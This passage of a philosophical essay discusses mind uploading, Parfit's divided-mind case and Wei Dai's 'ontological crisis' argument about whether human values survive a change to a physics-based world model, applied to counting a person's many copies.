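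The copies might also merge again. Parfit imagined dividing his mind during an exam, working on a problem in two ways at once and then reuniting it. He thought it natural to say that only one person had been involved, because the mind was soon reunited and there was only one body. Uploads could share a computer and reunite after an hour or never, so the number of people might depend on whether they later reunited.

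### Do people have a method for such cases?

People know that they are made of particles and still value one another. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) asks how they do so. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its goal refers to everyday objects, so when a prankster replaces its model of the world with particle physics, its utility function returns an error and the robot crashes.

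Dai thinks that people avoid having to decide which patterns of particles count as pain, or as themselves, because they never fully switch to describing the world in terms of physics. In everyday life they still divide the world into themselves, other people and mere matter, and their values refer to those things. They use physics only for particular purposes, such as predicting how something will move. Dai calls this rather clever, but doubts that it would work in a future with vast numbers of copied minds, or with group minds that have no clear boundaries between individuals.

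He also doubts that losing faith in God, the usual example of a human ontological crisis, is a severe one. A world of people and matter is much like one that also contains gods, whereas a world of particles is very different. If he is right, the fact that people have rebuilt their values after losing their faith is weak evidence that anyone could do the same after uploading.

Some commenters on Dai's post saw no crisis. One had no trouble eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms. Another argued that human values already apply to the physical world, because people have a process for recognising things in it and can keep using that process. This works for apples, and it would also work for Mara's copies, since an old friend who spoke to any of them would probably recognise her. But the process doesn't determine whether a thousand copies of Mara would be one friend or a thousand.

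Dai raises the possibility that there is no principled way to translate human values into a new ontology. A commenter replied that the problem is more likely to be too many translations than none. The totals for Mara's copies fit the reply better, because several rules that give the same answer for ordinary humans give different answers for her. Dai's worry still applies in a weaker form, because the many people who dislike arbitrary moral choices may find no principled reason to prefer one of those answers.

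The experiments suggest that people have no settled method for deciding whether a copy is the same person, since their answers changed when the text described how the copy felt. But people can reach workable decisions without a method, one dispute at a time, as judges and legislators did for frozen embryos and surrogate births. Uploading would make this harder, because a company could create a thousand claimants at once. The copies would also have views about how to count them, and a legislature could not hold a public vote on the matter without first deciding whether Mara and her copies share one vote or get one each.
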